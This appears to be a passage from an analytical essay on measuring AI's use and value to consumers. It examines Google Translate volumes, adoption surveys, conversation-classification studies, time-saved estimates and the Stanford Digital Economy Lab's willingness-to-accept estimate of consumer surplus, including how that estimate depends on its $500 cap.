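Google probably changed what it counts, since the figures otherwise mean that the number of users doubled after 2018 while the amount they translated fell by more than three-quarters. Yao's trillion covers Google Translate, Search, Lens (which translates text seen through a phone's camera) and Circle to Search (which translates text circled on a phone screen). Sheets (2025) gave the same total for the same four products eight months earlier, in *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*. Google didn't list the products behind the 2016 and 2018 figures.

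Web pages probably explain much of the difference. CRN's *CEO Sundar Pichai's 11 Top Remarks At Google I/O 2021* (2021) quotes Google's chief executive as saying that the company had translated more than 20 billion web pages in its Chrome browser in one month. According to HTTP Archive, a project that surveys the web, the median page in 2024 had roughly 320 to 400 visible words, depending on page type and device. At that length, 20 billion pages contain 6 to 8 trillion words. Even at 100 words a page, they would contain 2 trillion, twice the 2026 total. So unless people have largely stopped translating web pages, the 2026 figure must leave out Chrome. The 2018 figure is equivalent to about 13 billion pages, so it could easily include web pages translated in Chrome.

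This is only an inference, and there may also have been some real decline, since people can now translate with chatbots. Google could settle this by saying which products each figure covers and whether the figure includes paying businesses and automated requests from other software. Until it does, readers can't treat the three figures as a trend.

### Words, messages, users, minutes and tasks

Suppose a tenant pastes a 400-word letter from a landlord into a chatbot, asks what one clause means, and then asks for a polite reply. An analyst could count this in at least five ways:

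| Unit | Count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Words translated | 400 | Whether anyone read them, and how much they mattered |
| Messages | 3 | How long each was, and whether a follow-up was due to a bad answer |
| Users | 1 | How often the person uses the service |
| Minutes | 6, say | Whether the time was useful |
| Tasks | 1 or 3 | How difficult or important each task was |

Word counts give more weight to long documents, although a short translation may be more useful. Yao says the phrase people translated most was "thank you". Someone who looks it up adds two words to the total, while someone who opens a translated page of 2,000 words and closes it after a glance adds 1,000 times as many.

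Adding together companies' user counts overstates the number of people who use AI, because most people use several services. In a survey of American AI users by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, respondents used an average of 2.6 products each, so even accurate company counts would add up to 2.6 times the number of people. User counts also don't show how often people use AI. In the same survey, 44 percent said they used it frequently and 15 percent rarely, but each person counts as one user.

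Minutes look like a better measure of how much people use something, but more minutes can be good or bad. A user may spend 20 minutes with a chatbot because the conversation is interesting, because the first four translations were wrong, or because the habit has become hard to break. Tasks are closest to what people want done, but researchers have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. A tenant who asks a chatbot for several kinds of help with a landlord might count them all as one task.

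### Asking people whether they use AI

Surveys can include people who don't use a particular company's products, whom that company's own figures leave out. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, report that 61.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024. People with jobs are asked separately whether they use it for their job and outside it, and they count as users if they say yes to either. People without jobs answer a single question.

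The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. About 5,000 people answer each round online. They come from a commercial panel of about 15 million members, who receive at most a few dollars for taking part. The researchers choose respondents to match the population by age, sex, education, income, region and other traits, then weight the answers to correct for the remaining differences.

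People who join an online panel may be keener on technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't fully correct for that. A large error is less likely, though, because the survey's estimate of ChatGPT use was close to that of another survey, which picked home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

The count also depends on whether researchers survey firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025 in which about 18 percent of firms and about 41 percent of workers used AI. Both figures can be right. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth firm has 910. If only the large firm has adopted AI, and half its staff use it, then 10 percent of firms and about 46 percent of workers are users. Employees can also use a chatbot at work without their employer knowing, in which case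 the worker would report using AI and the firm would not.

Bick and colleagues study what people use AI for at work by asking respondents for their occupation and showing them its ten most important tasks, taken from an official American database. Respondents then say which tasks they do and which ones AI helps with. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but no task had a rate above 70 percent among the people doing it, so many people don't use AI even when others doing nearly the same work do.

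These results also test the "exposure" scores that Acemoglu and others have used to forecast AI's effects. The scores by Eloundou and colleagues explain about 5 to 50 percent of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the version. Based on one version, about 54 percent of receptionists were expected to use AI, but only 8 percent did. For operators of construction equipment, about 20 percent were expected to use it and 61 percent did. The numbers for any one occupation are rough because some have few respondents, but a forecast that treats exposure as use could still be far off.

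For translation, the main weakness of these surveys is that they ask about "generative AI". Google Translate now runs partly on Google's Gemini models, but someone who has used it every day since 2012 may think of it as a dictionary and say they don't use generative AI.

### Classifying conversations

AI companies can count uses from their records of what people typed, which don't depend on users' memory or on what they understand by "generative AI". The best-known study of such records is by Chatterji and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI's economists and Deming. Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025) reports that the team analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found that 73 percent of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Writing made up 40 percent of work use. Translation, which the team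 counts as writing, made up about 4.5 percent of all messages.

The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT may have risen despite the shift toward private use. Work's share fell from 47 to 27 percent, so the number rose if total messages grew by more than 74 percent, which is not much for a service that was growing so quickly.

The 4.5 percent is also hard to compare with Google's figures because messages vary so much in length. A 3,000-word contract can be one message, while someone practising Spanish may send 40 short ones. The figure probably leaves out a good deal of translation too. If a Polish speaker asks in Polish about an English tax form and gets an answer in Polish, the chatbot has done a translator's work, but a classifier would probably label the conversation as tax advice.

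The newest comparable study, by Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, uses 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, sorted the interactions into work and private use, summarised them, and grouped similar ones together. It discarded groups with fewer than ten users and matched the rest to official lists of work tasks and daily activities. The researchers, who nearly all work for Google, found that over 86 percent of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode (a chatbot inside Google Search) were private:

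| Activity | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Socialising, relaxing and leisure | 26.4% |
| Education | 20.7% |
| Work | 13.5% |
| Household activities | 11% |
| Personal care | 9% |
| Shopping | 5.2% |
| Professional and personal care services | 4.8% |

The study excludes Google Translate. It also gives no overall share for translation, because it sorts private conversations by purpose. Translating a letter from the tax office, for example, would presumably count as dealing with the government. Translation appears in the work data, where one common task was rewriting material such as news reports in other languages. Only about a third of all conversations were in English.

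Iscenko and colleagues mistakenly treat the share of conversations about work as the share of people who use AI for work. They multiply the number of people who use the Gemini app or AI Mode each month by this share, about 14 percent, and conclude that between 135 and 260 million people use them for work. But if ten people each have 86 personal conversations and 14 about work, 14 percent of the conversations are about work, while all ten people use AI for work. The true number could be much higher than 260 million, or lower if a few people have most of the work conversations.

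Surveys and conversation records also disagree about which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with data from ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and found that no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). Software classed more than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations as editing written documents, although only 2.4 percent of workers have jobs that officially include that task. The software classifies the text, usually without information about the user's occupation. If a nurse uses AI to translate a patient's discharge instructions, the software might record the task as translating a document, but the nurse would probably choose something like explaining treatment to patients in the survey.

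The survey seems better for showing which jobs AI is changing, because it records people's occupations and includes people who don't use AI. Conversation records are probably better for counting basic activities such as writing and translating, at least when people do them openly and in the chatbot the researchers are studying.

### Translation that people don't notice

People know when they open a translation app, but they may not notice that a shopping website has already translated the reviews they are reading. Neither survey questions nor chatbot records would capture that unnoticed use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes a similar problem with AI in search results and customer service, which people may overlook when they say how much AI is worth to them.

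Uses of AI in video are also hard to count. Analytics India Magazine reported in 2022 that YouTube was offering automatically translated captions in 16 languages. A viewer who uses them to follow a cookery programme may not think of that as using AI. Slator's *Google Translation Machine Translation Volumes Among Topics at Google IO Conference* (2021) reports that Google's live captions covered 250,000 hours of speech a day. At 150 words a minute, that is over 2 billion words a day, more than twice what Lens was translating at the time. But captions in the speaker's own language aren't translations, and Google didn't say how many of the hours were translated.

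Companies could count AI translations, because their computers produce them. But if a shop translates 1 million reviews into 20 languages and customers read only 2 percent of the translations, the count will be 50 times the number read. To measure use, the shop would have to count the translations that customers looked at, and even then it wouldn't know whether they helped anyone choose.

### Replacing a relative's help

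Before translation apps, many immigrants relied on a bilingual relative, often a child. Suppose a daughter spends an hour every Sunday going through her father's post. Nobody pays her, so if her father starts using a free app instead, market statistics don't change. She gets the hour back, and he can read a letter from his doctor without showing it to her. But he may lose her judgment about which letters are urgent.

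Economists count unpaid work like hers as productive if you could pay someone else to do it for you, which includes translating the post but not watching television. In a comment published with the Google study, the economist Diane Coyle points out that statistical agencies collect far less data on unpaid work than on paid work, although some estimates put the value of unpaid work at a very large fraction of GDP. Technology can also move work from businesses into the home. A family that used to pay $80 for a translation and now spends 20 minutes doing it with an app has taken over part of the translator's job, but official statistics don't record those 20 minutes.

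People also use AI at work for tasks that belong to someone else's job. TechFinitive's *Here's how we're using AI* describes an OpenAI study of 800,000 messages from American users, in which 17 percent of work messages were about such tasks. This was more common in small teams, and OpenAI's researchers suggest that people there turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. In some of these cases AI replaces a favour from a colleague or paid work by a contractor, and in others the work wouldn't have been done without it.

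Iscenko and colleagues found that people ask AI about government services almost 20 times as much as would be expected from the time they spend on them. They also found that about half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters happened outside normal office hours, and they compare this to keeping those offices open around the clock. But office hours are only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so people asked these questions at a higher rate while offices were open. Still, some of the people who asked at midnight probably had nobody else to ask, and such use is worth knowing about even if it replaces no one's work.

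### Pricing every word as if a human had translated it

The quickest way to put a dollar value on a count is to multiply it by what a professional would charge. At an illustrative ten cents a word, Yao's trillion words a month would cost $100 billion, or $1.2 trillion a year. That is more than 16 times Nimdzi's figure for the whole language industry, and about $1,200 a year for each of Google's billion users.

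The multiplication is correct, but the $1.2 trillion measures neither savings nor benefit. Most of those users would have done without, guessed, or asked a friend rather than pay $100 a month for translation. If 1 percent of the words would otherwise have gone to a paid translator, people saved $12 billion. At 6 percent, they saved about $72 billion, which already seems implausibly high because it is roughly the size of the entire translation industry.

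The other words are worth something, but less than the human price. If someone would pay a cent a word to read a foreign news story and gets it free, the benefit is one cent a word. Using the human price of ten cents would repeat the replacement-cost error. In the imaginary town, the demand curve showed how large that error was, but Google's figures include nothing like a demand curve.

There also aren't enough translators. At 2,500 words a day and 20 days a month, a professional translates 50,000 words a month, so translating a trillion words a month would take 20 million full-time translators. Trying to hire that many would push the price far above ten cents, so the calculation uses a price that couldn't exist at that volume.

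For a few uses, ten cents may be too low. Ten cents wouldn't bring an interpreter to a road accident within a minute, and someone who urgently needed to tell a paramedic about an allergy might pay hundreds of dollars for a dozen words. Such cases are a reason for separate estimates, but they don't justify applying the human price to a trillion words of menus, song lyrics and greetings.

Any confusion in the word count also carries over into the estimate. The 2018 figure of 143 billion words a day gives $5.2 trillion a year by the same calculation. The estimate for 2026 is $4 trillion lower, most likely because Google stopped counting web pages rather than because free translation lost value. The app had no revenue in 2018 because, according to TechSpot's *Google Translate still is not monetized despite converting over 100 billion words*, Google neither charged the public for it nor showed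 advertisements in it.

### Counting the time people save

Time saved looks like a better measure, because people can save time whether or not they pay for anything. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes how the Real-Time Population Survey asks about time saved at work. People who used generative AI for their job in the past week say how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. They choose from brackets ranging from less than one hour to more than four, and everyone who didn't use AI counts as saving no time.

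The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the time workers reported saving with generative AI came to 2.2 percent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024. AI had assisted with 6.3 percent of all working hours, and 39.2 percent of workers had used it for their job in the past week. In a 40-hour week, 2.2 percent is 53 minutes per worker, or about two and a quarter hours per AI user. Those users spent about 6.4 hours working with AI, so by their own account the same work would have taken about 8.7 hours without it.

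The brackets make this less precise than it looks, because "more than four hours" could mean five or 20, and the researchers have to choose a number. People may also forget the time they spent rewriting prompts or correcting mistakes.

A bigger problem is the phrase "the same amount of work". Suppose a salesperson uses AI to translate 30 customer reviews in ten minutes, and would have needed six hours with a dictionary. They would correctly answer the survey question with almost six hours. But without AI they would have skipped the reviews, so AI saved them no time. It let them do something new, which may be valuable, but not because it freed six hours.

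Measuring in hours can produce as large an error as measuring in dollars. If a person with a dictionary can translate 300 words an hour, translating a trillion words a month would take 40 billion hours a year. BEA values an hour of household work at $12.02, which would make those hours worth about $480 billion. But almost nobody would have done this work, and most of Google's users live in countries where wages are far lower than in the United States. If people would otherwise have translated 2 percent of the words themselves, the figure drops to under $10 billion, even at the American rate.

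Iscenko and colleagues use the same $12.02 an hour to value the time AI might save American households. The average American spends 17.8 hours a week on cooking, shopping, housework, childcare, repairs and similar work. Saving 0.5 percent of that time, about five minutes a week, would be worth $56 a year per adult, or $14.9 billion nationally. Saving 5 percent would be worth about $149 billion. The tenfold difference comes from the assumed time saving, and the conversation data don't show where in that range the actual saving falls. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive evidence on how much time AI saves at home. Their summary also values a saving of 30 minutes a week at roughly $100 billion, but the method they describe gives about $84 billion.

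Valuing time at an hourly rate also assumes that every minute is equally useful. In 2018 Google estimated that Autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a search as someone types, saved people more than 200 years of typing a day. If a billion people used Search that day, each saved about six seconds. At $12.02 an hour, the total time saved would be worth $7.7 billion a year, although few people can do much with six seconds. The daughter, however, could spend the hour she gets back on Sunday seeing friends or working an extra shift.

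Time saved works best as a measure for a regular task that people would have done anyway, when it frees a block of time long enough to use for something else. Her father's post meets both conditions. Suppose he used to spend no time on it, and now spends 20 minutes a week on it with the app while she spends ten minutes checking the difficult letters. The family then saves 30 minutes a week, worth about $6 at $12.02 an hour. This calculation leaves out his privacy and treats his time as worth the same as hers.

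Much everyday translation, though, has no earlier task to compare it with. According to Yao, over a third of sessions with Google's live translation tool last longer than five minutes, and people use it for things like job interviews and catching up with family. Someone who uses a phone to translate a 20-minute conversation with a Turkish neighbour, after years of only nodding, hasn't saved any time.

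## How much is AI worth to its users beyond what they pay?

A phone app that translates a conversation with a Turkish neighbour saves no time and may bring in no revenue, but its user could still say how much money would make up for losing it. Economists use answers like this to estimate consumer surplus for products without a price. In the best-known estimate for AI, economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put American users' surplus at $172 billion a year as of March 2026. Their survey is decent evidence that some people value AI very highly, but the $172 billion depends on a few dozen answers and on a limit the economists chose.

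### Paying people to leave Facebook

This line of work started with an experiment in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019). The researchers offered each American Facebook user in the study one sum, between $1 and $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. Different people saw different sums, so the share who refused each one traces out a demand curve without anyone having to name a price.

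The researchers picked one respondent in 200 at random and carried out that person's choice. If that person had agreed to leave, the researchers paid them at the end of the month, after checking that they had stayed away. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would leave for $40 but refuses $50 in the hope of getting more loses the chance of $50.

The median user needed $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error ($32 to $72 and $27 to $52) overlap so much that the value may not have fallen.

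Students in a Dutch laboratory also risked actually losing access to the services they valued. They asked for a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter. In another Dutch experiment, described in Brynjolfsson's GDP-B paper, 213 students stated the least they would accept to give up their phone cameras for a month. For one student in 50, the researchers drew a random price. If it was higher than the student's figure, they covered the cameras with signed tape that broke if peeled off, and paid the student a month later if the tape was intact. The median figure was about €68, for a component that costs perhaps $20 to $35 to make.

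The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), covered Facebook users in 13 countries. According to Brynjolfsson's slides from a 2025 conference, about 40,000 people took part, one in 50 had their choice carried out, and about 400 left Facebook for pay. The slides give a median valuation of $31 a month, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Five of the eight authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and has an interest in a high figure. But *How much is social media worth?* reports results from two other teams that also paid people to stop using Facebook. They ran auctions in which users bid the amount they would need to be paid, under rules that made an honest bid the best strategy.

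Paying people to actually give up a service is expensive, so researchers often ask hypothetical questions instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected 64,940 hypothetical answers through Google Surveys, for as little as ten cents each. The median American respondent said they would need $17,530 to go a year without search engines, $8,414 without email and $3,648 without online maps.

### Being paid to lose something and paying to get it

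These experiments measure willingness to accept (WTA), while Marshall's tea prices measured willingness to pay (WTP). Economists usually prefer WTA for products people already use, because it is the sum that would leave them as well off without the product as they are with it.

What people can afford limits how much they would pay for a service (WTP), but not how much they would demand to give it up (WTA). The 2017 median WTA values for eight kinds of online service, including search, email and maps, add up to about $32,000 a year. Someone who earns $30,000 couldn't pay that much, but could honestly refuse it as compensation if losing search and email would mean losing their job. People also tend to say they would pay very little for a service that has always been free, partly in protest at the idea of a charge.

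On the other hand, people often hate losing something more than they would enjoy getting it, which raises WTA. *What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, cites a 2002 review in which WTA averaged about seven times WTP. Dividing the Stanford total by seven gives about $24 billion, which the blogger considers a more honest figure.

That division is too crude, because seven is an average over many kinds of goods and nobody has shown that it fits chatbots. WTA is also the better guide to what Americans would lose if AI tools disappeared, while WTP is the better guide to how much companies could charge for them. The $172 billion may therefore be a fair estimate of the loss, even though AI companies couldn't collect that much by raising prices.

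For people who already pay, willingness to accept (WTA) measures consumer surplus directly, so researchers don't need to subtract subscription fees. Suppose a subscriber gets $50 of benefit a month from a chatbot that costs $20. Giving it up also saves the $20, so $30 is enough compensation, which equals the consumer surplus.

### Adding the benefit to GDP

GDP-B is Brynjolfsson's proposal for reporting these values alongside GDP (the B stands for benefits). In the simpler version, he and his colleagues treat the value of a free product as extra income. They combined the two Facebook surveys to get a median value of $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. For 202 million American users in 2017, they added $102 billion to a GDP of $19.39 trillion. They added nothing for 2003 because Facebook didn't exist yet. This raises total growth between 2003 and 2017 from 28.82 to 29.50 percent, a difference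 of 0.05 percentage points a year.

A second version also needs the price at which nobody would use Facebook. The economists estimated it by drawing a straight line through the survey results and extending it to zero users. They left out the lowest and highest offers ($1 and $1,000) because a few careless answers there could tilt the line. On that basis, Facebook had made Americans $231 billion better off by 2017. Including those two offers would have raised the estimate to $1,013 billion.

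Users of free services put up with advertisements and hand over data, so critics sometimes object that these services aren't really free. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the answers already allow for this, because people who dislike the advertisements will want less money to leave. That is an advantage over the BEA barter method, which values free content at roughly what it costs to produce.

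The economics blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) objects that every product has some consumer surplus, and adding it for only a few products can distort growth. If people ask a chatbot questions that they used to type into a free search engine, the chatbot's surplus rises and the search engine's falls. Accounts that add only the chatbot's surplus will overstate growth.

### The survey of AI users

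The Stanford Digital Economy Lab surveyed 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and published its full method in April 2026. After discarding unreliable responses, it kept 1,491 from the first survey and 1,908 from the second. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and quotas matched them to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who had never used generative AI left the survey after two questions. The rest typically took a little over three minutes to say how they used it and whether they would accept a sum of money to give up "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next day.

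The sum was $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500, chosen at random, and each person saw only one. The economists then fitted a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no answers. It gives the share of users who would accept an offer of p dollars:

share accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β × ln p))

Here α sets how willing people are in general and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median WTA is the offer that half would accept, which works out as e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, from zero up to the highest offer:

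mean = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (1 − share accepting) dp

This is Dupuit's footbridge again, with dollars in place of centimes. If 44 percent of users would refuse $20, the twentieth dollar adds 44 cents to the mean. Adding up every dollar from the first to the five-hundredth gives $124.50 a month for March 2026. To get a national total, the Lab multiplied by its estimate of the number of American users, which it took from Bick, Blandin and Deming's adoption survey, and by 12 months:

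$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion

For July 2025, the same calculation used $98 per user per month and 98.78 million users, which gives $116.2 billion a year. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from the higher value per user, $19 billion from the larger number of users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two.

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update, the total reached $183 billion, but the monthly value per user had fallen slightly since March, probably by about $5. If the Lab used the 61.8 percent adoption rate that Bick and colleagues report for the second quarter, there were about 127 million users, and the average value per user was just under $120 a month. All of the growth in the total since March would then have come from new users.

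The earlier figure of $97 billion for 2024 is probably not fully independent of the later $116 billion. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's calculation, which multiplies $98 by 82 million users and 12 months. The $98 matches the mean for July 2025, so they probably combined 2025 answers with a 2024 user count. If so, the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion only shows that more people were using AI.

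The April paper also contains two slips. It gives the growth in users as 21 percent, but the growth calculated from its own numbers is 17 percent. It also gives the median for July 2025 as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. Depending on which is right, the median had more than tripled or risen fivefold by March 2026. Neither slip affects the $172 billion figure.

### A few dozen people and a cap

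The median in March 2026 was $11.48, less than a tenth of the mean. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives about $16 billion a year, but stevenc81 is wrong to treat this as an alternative estimate of the total, because a total has to count the full value to those who value AI most, which the median ignores. The GDP-B paper did use medians for Facebook, to limit the influence of extreme answers, so comparing the $102 billion for Facebook with the $172 billion for AI means comparing a median with a mean. The median American user valued Facebook in 2017 nearly four times as highly as the median user valued AI in 2026.

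According to the Lab, 12 percent refused even $500. The formula counts each of them as valuing AI at exactly $500, so they contribute $60 (12% × $500) to the mean of $124.50. That is almost half the mean, and it accounts for $83 billion of the national total. Each person saw only one of seven offers, so only about 273 people saw the $500 offer, and about 33 of them refused it.

With a group that small, chance could easily have produced a refusal rate of 8 or 16 percent. Each percentage point changes the mean by $5, so the mean could be $20 higher or lower. The logit curve reduces this error somewhat by combining the answers to all seven offers, but the Lab gives no margin of error for the mean. The $26.50 increase between July 2025 and March 2026 may be partly or even mostly due to chance.

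The published median and mean are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve, in which β must be about 0.41:

share refusing ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ 11.48)^0.41)

By this curve, more than a quarter of users would give up AI for a month in return for a single dollar. It also shows how much the total depends on where the economists stopped counting:

| Cap on one user's monthly value | Users who would refuse that sum | Mean with this cap | US total for a year |
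|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 44% | $11 | $15 billion |
| $50 | 35% | $23 | $31 billion |
| $100 | 29% | $39 | $53 billion |
| $200 | 24% | $65 | $89 billion |
| $500 (used by the Lab) | 17–18% | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | 14% | $202 | $279 billion |

Without a cap, the mean would be infinite, because the curve falls so slowly that each doubling of the cap adds more to the mean than the one before. An infinite benefit makes no sense, so some cap is necessary. But nobody in the survey saw an offer above $500, so the answers can't show where the cap should be.

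The Lab calls its cap conservative because some people would surely want more than $500. A freelance programmer who would lose $3,000 of work without AI, for example, counts as only $500. But the curve fits poorly at the top, where it predicts that 17 or 18 percent of users would refuse $500, when 12 percent actually did. If refusals fell in a straight line from the curve's 24 percent at $200 to the observed 12 percent at $500, the mean would be about $7 lower and the total about $9 billion lower.

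Some people may also click "no" because they distrust the offer or can't be bothered to think about it, rather than because they value AI highly. If 5 percent of respondents did that and cared little about AI, they would add almost $25 to the mean and almost $35 billion to the total. High refusal rates do occur when the money is real, though. In the American Facebook experiments, more than 20 percent of users turned down $1,000. But each had only a one in 200 chance of getting the money, so refusing cost them $5 on average.

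### Other reasons the figure could be too high or too low

Nobody in the AI survey lost access to anything or received the money offered, although *Accounting for free goods in GDP* wrongly assumes that the stakes were real. People often exaggerate what things are worth to them when the question is hypothetical, which would make the total too high. For Facebook, however, Brynjolfsson reports that people wanted more money when the choice was real. The same pattern for AI would make the total too low. A test with real payments would settle this, but it is harder to run for AI. The Facebook researchers could see when a participant had last been online, but someone who agreed to give up AI could use any of a dozen chatbots on a borrowed laptop without the researchers knowing.

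The sample probably makes the figure too high. People who answer online surveys for pay probably use AI more than other AI users do, and frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, adding about $37 a month to the median. A quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, either their own or their employer's, whereas about 5.6 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide pay for it, by stevenc81's figures. Americans may well be more likely to pay, and the survey covers every AI product, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the survey attracted enthusiasts. Brynjolfsson's slides also mention that some people now have chatbots fill in surveys for them, which would give them an unusual reason to value AI, but the Lab screened for this.

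Multiplying the value of one month by 12 could understate or overstate what a year of AI is worth to users. The Lab thinks that people might want more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a year, since they could get through a month by postponing things. In the Facebook experiments, a month was worth 4.5 times as much as a week, slightly more than its length would suggest. But when researchers asked hypothetically about a year without Facebook, people valued it at only about ten times the monthly amount. Multiplying by ten instead of 12 would reduce the AI total to $144 billion.

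The question is about giving up every AI tool, which is right for valuing AI as a whole but would greatly overstate the value of one company's product, because most people who lost ChatGPT could switch to Gemini the same day. Some respondents may have read "any AI tool" as just one tool and accepted less money, which would make the total too low. stevenc81 argues instead that the estimate should be about half as large, because people without AI could still use Google Search, Wikipedia and their colleagues. But respondents would have kept all of those during the month in question, so their answers should already allow for them.

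More worryingly, similar questions have produced very different answers. In a survey from December 2024 and March 2025, which Brynjolfsson calls very preliminary, the median value of ChatGPT alone was $25 a month. In December 2024 the Lab also asked 502 people about giving up all AI tools, and the median was $0.52. ChatGPT can't be worth nearly 50 times as much as a group of tools that includes it. The samples were different, but the results suggest that people don't have a firm idea of what AI is worth to them and that their answers depend on how researchers ask.

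The Lab's total is too low because it counts only users aged 18 to 64, which leaves out teenagers and older people. Respondents may also not have thought of the AI inside search engines and customer service, which would lower the total further.

Almost half of the respondents use AI for their jobs, which complicates the estimate. If AI lets an employee finish early, the free time is a gain to the employee and belongs in consumer surplus. But if the employee values AI because it brings in sales commissions, those commissions are already in GDP, so adding the survey value to GDP counts them twice. The survey doesn't measure the employer's gain.

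### Why so few people pay $20 a month

stevenc81 thinks ordinary behaviour disproves the survey. If the average user values AI at $124.50 a month, the blogger asks, why do more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users decline to pay $20?

Part of the answer is that the average valuation isn't typical of users. By the fitted curve, 56 percent of users would give up AI for $20 a month, so they shouldn't be expected to pay $20 for it. The rest can use a free version, so the $20 buys them only what the paid version adds, such as higher limits and better models. Someone who got $60 of benefit from the free version and $70 from the paid one would gain only $10 by paying $20, and would be right not to subscribe.

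The objection would be stronger if every free version disappeared. If 44 percent of users then paid $20, the survey's estimate would look about right, and if only 10 percent did, it would look much too high. Even when people answer honestly, though, the amount they would pay to keep something is usually lower than the amount they would accept to give it up. AI companies sometimes tighten the limits on free use, and an economist with access to their records could learn a lot from how many people then subscribe.

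### Comparing the benefit with revenue

The first estimate, for 2024, became famous for being about 14 times as large as revenue. For revenue, Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, counted what OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States. In the April paper, the Lab compared an estimate of $172 billion with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion, a ratio of 12 to 1, and concluded that users get most of the gain.

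The two sides of the second comparison don't match. The Lab describes the $14.2 billion as what those four companies earned from consumers in 2025, excluding businesses. But the figure comes from Gartner's July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models, which covers all vendors and includes businesses. Gartner's analyst described foundation models, which make up most of the total, as an area of "spending by organizations". The Lab argues that a worldwide figure must be at least as high as the American one, so the true ratio can only be larger. That would be correct if the figure included every chatbot subscription, but Gartner's category is so narrow that it probably misses many.

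The dates don't match either, because the surplus is for March 2026 and the revenue is a forecast for 2025. Using the July surplus of $183 billion and Gartner's current 2026 revenue forecast of $28.3 billion lowers the ratio to between 6 and 7.

stevenc81 uses much broader revenue figures and reaches the opposite conclusion. In 2025, by the blogger's count, American businesses spent $37 billion on AI and consumers spent about $12 billion on subscriptions. After reducing the surplus to about $25 billion, the blogger argues that AI companies now capture more than consumers do. But most of that revenue comes from businesses, and the survey doesn't measure what businesses gain. A company that pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million adds $1 million to the revenue side and nothing to the surplus side.

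A fairer comparison would count only American consumers on both sides. Using the blogger's $12 billion, the ratio of value to revenue for 2025 is about 10 to 1 with the Lab's cap of $500, and it would be much lower with a cap of $100. Consumers probably do get more than they pay for, since few people keep paying for something that isn't worth the price and most users pay nothing. But the size of the ratio depends mostly on the cap and on which revenue figure is used.

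Revenue also doesn't measure how much the companies gain. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. So even an exact ratio of users' surplus to revenue wouldn't show how users and companies divide the benefit.

### Nordhaus and the share that innovators keep

The Lab finds its result consistent with William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept only around 3 percent of the gains from new technology. Other writers give different figures for the same research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2.2 percent, from a 2004 working paper, and Harford's *It's tough turning ideas into gold* (2015) gives 3.7 percent. The higher figure may come from a later version, Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), which also concludes that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction.

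Nordhaus reasoned that an innovation lowers the cost of making something. The innovator keeps the saving as profit unless rivals copy the innovation and drive the price down, in which case the saving goes to customers. He compared productivity with profits in American business from 1948 to 2001 to see how much of each improvement had turned into extra profit. In the 2004 version of his paper, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the saving, and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up.

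Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever, and the innovator's profit is $7 in the first year and falls by 20 percent each year after that. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, society's savings are worth $1,000 today and the innovator's profits are worth about $23, or 2.3 percent of the savings, which is close to Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus's figure therefore covers profit above a normal return over the whole life of an innovation, averaged across the economy. The Lab's comparison uses one year's revenue from one technology. Dividing $14.2 billion by the sum of revenue and surplus gives 7.6 percent, more than twice Nordhaus's share, but the two numbers measure such different things that neither supports or contradicts the other.

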